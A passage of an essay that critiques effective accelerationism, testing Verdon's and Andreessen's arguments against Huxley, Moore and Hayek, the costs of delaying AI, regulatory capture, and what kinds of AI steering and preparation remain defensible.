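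The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, rejected evolution as a moral guide in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He warned that "fittest" sounds like "best", but which organisms are fittest depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley agreed that moral feelings had evolved, but he argued that immoral ones had too, and that a thief therefore follows nature as much as a philanthropist does. He concluded that ethical progress depends on combating the "cosmic process" instead of imitating it.

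In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore criticized Spencer for treating "more evolved" as if it meant "better". Someone can agree that a behaviour is more evolved and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Some philosophers reply that two terms can refer to the same thing even if their meanings don't reveal it, as "water" and "H₂O" do. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O, and Verdon has no comparable evidence that goodness is the capture of free energy. Selection inside the body also favours tumours, and a reader commenting under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because her death is the will of the universe.

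Verdon also says that progress is inevitable. If so, it doesn't need a movement to support it. But if people can speed it up, they may also be able to change its direction. "Accelerate or die" gives each competitor a reason to keep up, just as each tree in a forest has to compete with its neighbours for height, but all the trees could still be better off if they were all shorter. Verdon doubts that an agreement to slow down would hold, because he expects America and China would both secretly carry on. That is a serious practical objection to a pause, but it doesn't show that the race is good.

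Verdon's better reply to Moore is to value intelligence for its own sake. On Manifold, he called more intelligence for civilization "the ultimate good". This premise is openly moral, so he doesn't need to derive values from physics. Verdon and Bayeslord also compare human-centred views of intelligence to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. But people who stop thinking that only humans matter usually extend their concern to other creatures that can feel. Verdon dismisses effective altruists' interest in shrimp farms as a distraction, although few moral concerns are less centred on humans.

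Someone who values intelligence even without experience would have to prefer a galaxy of unconscious calculators to a smaller civilization of happy people. That position is consistent, but most people would reject it. It also wouldn't justify leaving competition alone, because selection increases intelligence only where intelligence improves fitness. For example, the agents that paid for tokens became much worse at arithmetic.

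### The case that does not need biology

The best argument against steering comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek considered what happens when a source of tin disappears. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without needing to know why. No planner could collect everything these people know about which uses of tin they can give up. Andreessen relies on this argument when he writes that the people closest to the buyer have information that central planners lack.

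Competition also has a strong record. When Germany reunified in 1990, East German workers produced well under half as much as West German ones. South Koreans now have more than twenty times the income of North Koreans, according to the Bank of Korea's estimates. But these comparisons are between markets and central planning, so they are poor evidence for leaving markets unsteered. West Germany had antitrust law and extensive social insurance, and South Korea's government directed credit to chosen industries during its fastest growth.

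Delaying AI also does harm, and Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. If AI would save 100,000 lives a year, a year's delay would lead to 100,000 deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of a disaster that kills all eight billion people by more than one in 80,000. Nobody can estimate such a small change in risk, so this calculation doesn't settle whether to delay.

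Those in power can also use steering for their own benefit. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports suspicions that large AI labs welcome regulation because they hope to influence it. Verdon argues that concentrated power attracts people who want it for themselves, and that badly run companies die out more easily than badly run governments. These are good reasons for caution, but companies can lobby for exemptions as well as for rules. In a June 2026 Techdirt opinion piece, Mike Masnick argued that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz had backed Donald Trump for access and power, not to protect AI as they had claimed. Masnick can't be certain of their motives, but investors have a large stake in how governments treat their companies.

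### Which kinds of steering remain open

The economic case against steering is strongest when steering requires detailed knowledge or lets officials favour particular firms. A government that chose which AI products companies should build would know less than the companies' engineers and customers. A licence that only three companies could afford would protect those three from competition.

The argument is much weaker against a pollution tax. A government has to estimate the damage to set the tax, but it doesn't have to know how to run a power station. The tax also gives firms information that was missing from prices. Hayek himself wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours are compatible with competition. Rules on liability and hidden fees are similarly general.

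Verdon now accepts some central control. On Manifold, he said that only a few "bits of control" should come down from the top because so little information reaches it. His example was a central bank that makes a single choice. A pollution tax is also a single number. For AI, he thinks no regulation is best until people understand how the technology works.

Waiting is reasonable if there will be time to correct mistakes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade while people and institutions stay as slow as they are now. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse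 don't claim that faster progress would be worse overall, but they recommend preparing early, for example by spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties.

Verdon wants something similar, because he most fears one company or country getting far ahead in AI. But competition alone may not prevent this, because a leader can use its AI to extend its lead. In a 2026 debate with Verdon, Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defended a more careful kind of acceleration meant to avoid concentrated power and loss of control (a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*). Verdon and Bayeslord have also said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, according to The New Atlantis. An unsteered market would fund that work only as far as customers or investors would pay for it.
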